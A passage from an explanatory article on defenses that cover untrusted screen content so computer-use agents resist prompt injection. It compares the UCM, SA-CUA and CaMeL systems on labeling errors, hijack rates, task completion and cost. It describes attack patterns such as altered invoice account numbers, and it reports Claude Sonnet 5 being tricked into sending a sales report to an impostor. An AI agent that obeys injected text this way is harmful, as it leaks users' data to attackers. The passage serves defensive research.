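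Choudhary and colleagues wrote their labels by hand, using 18 rules for the forum and 123 for the shop's administration pages. Nikolić and colleagues would like website owners to write the labels, since owners know which parts of their pages display other people's text. The team needed 15 to 30 rules for each of three real sites, which is little work for a company that welcomes agents.

A single missing label can let attacks succeed. When Nikolić and colleagues deliberately marked one hostile issue description as trusted, the attack success rate against UCM rose from zero to 6%, close to the 8% for the agent that had only a warning.

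A model can write the rules instead, working from a copy of the page with all the text removed so that nothing on the page can influence it. In Nikolić and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed none of the kinds of untrusted element on Reddit, but it missed 5.8% of them on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab, which is too many to guarantee that untrusted content can't steer the agent.

Desktop programs are harder, because they have no website owner and often no page structure. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, built SA-CUA for them. It reads the accessibility tree and reverses the default, covering the whole content area and uncovering only what its rules identify as safe. A missing rule therefore hides a harmless button instead of exposing a hostile message. Menus, toolbars and the user's own files stay visible. The test software recorded which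 files were the user's, but a computer with years of downloads and shared folders may have no such record.

Automatic labeling currently either exposes too much untrusted content or hides too much trusted content. Seip and colleagues checked the labels on 160 screens from 18 websites and 13 desktop programs. SA-CUA left no untrusted free text visible, but it hid 62% of the trusted content with the better of two rule-writing models and 77% with the other. UCM's automatic method, applied to the web pages, hid only about 5% of the trusted content but left 37% to 44% of the untrusted free text visible. These results are far worse than Nikolić and colleagues' own figures, partly because Seip and colleagues count every item on the page instead of kinds of element, and use a broader definition of untrusted.

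Unlike the tests of Secure-CUA, those of SA-CUA included attacks. The table shows the results with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, as the planner.

| Test | Tasks hijacked, unprotected | Completed, unprotected | Completed, CaMeL | Completed, SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task doesn't require reading the injection | 4.8% | 81.7% | 61.1% | 88.9% |
| The injection is mixed with content the task needs | 46.2% | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
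| The attacker replaces a value the task needs | 43.6% | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| OSWorld tasks without attacks | – | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| UCM's website tasks without attacks | – | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

No attack succeeded against CaMeL or SA-CUA. SA-CUA performs nearly as well as the unprotected agent on tasks with attacks, but much worse on tasks without them. The attack tasks mostly involve values SA-CUA can check elsewhere, while many ordinary tasks depend on information it can't check. The OSWorld row covers only 36 tasks, so its percentages are rough.

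SA-CUA is also expensive to run. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the planner, it used 7.5 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, or 4.2 times as many if the provider stores and reuses its lengthy fixed instructions. Training a model to work with covered screens might shorten those instructions.

A correctly labeled screen gives the same protection however good the attacker is, while a well-trained model with ordinary safeguards can resist some attacks and still fail against stronger ones. Seip and colleagues gave ten of their hardest attack tasks to Claude Opus 5, which resisted every attack and completed every task. Claude Sonnet 5 fell for two of the attacks, both times sending a sales report to an impostor. Because there were only ten tasks, Opus 5's true failure rate on attacks like these could be as high as about 26%. It also failed badly against a stronger attacker in Anthropic's coding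 test.

### When the agent copies a lie

These designs limit what untrusted content can make an agent do, but none of them can ensure that the content is true. If a customer review claims that a lamp is fireproof, Secure-CUA will copy the claim into the Description field and satisfy both of its formulas. If an attacker has changed the account number on an invoice, an agent with permission to pay it can copy the altered number without error.

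Untrusted text can also lose its protection when an agent copies it into a trusted place. Nikolić and colleagues treat a shop's official product descriptions as trusted. If the store owner's agent pastes a stranger's review into one, a shopper's agent that uses the same rule would read the review uncovered, including any instruction in it. Secure-CUA keeps the pasted text covered for the agent that pasted it, but not for other people's agents.

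SA-CUA catches some false values by checking them against a source the attacker doesn't control. Suppose a user wants a Python package that prints colored text, and a forum post recommends one called termcolor. Before installing it, SA-CUA compares the name with what the planner already knew or with a curated list of packages. It checks email addresses against the user's contact book. The forum post doesn't affect which answer counts as correct, so an attacker can make the check fail but can't get a different name accepted. The check depends on a reliable source, and Seip and colleagues accept GitHub as an authority for some values even though anyone can publish there.

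COBRA prompts the user for an important value when neither the request nor an approved source supplies it. This interrupts the user far less often than requiring approval for every step, and the user has to supply a fact instead of clicking "Allow".

Some facts have no independent source. If a user asks for a used laptop with a good battery, the only evidence about the battery may be the seller's description. SA-CUA can't complete such a purchase without losing its guarantee, so the user has to decide whether to believe the seller.
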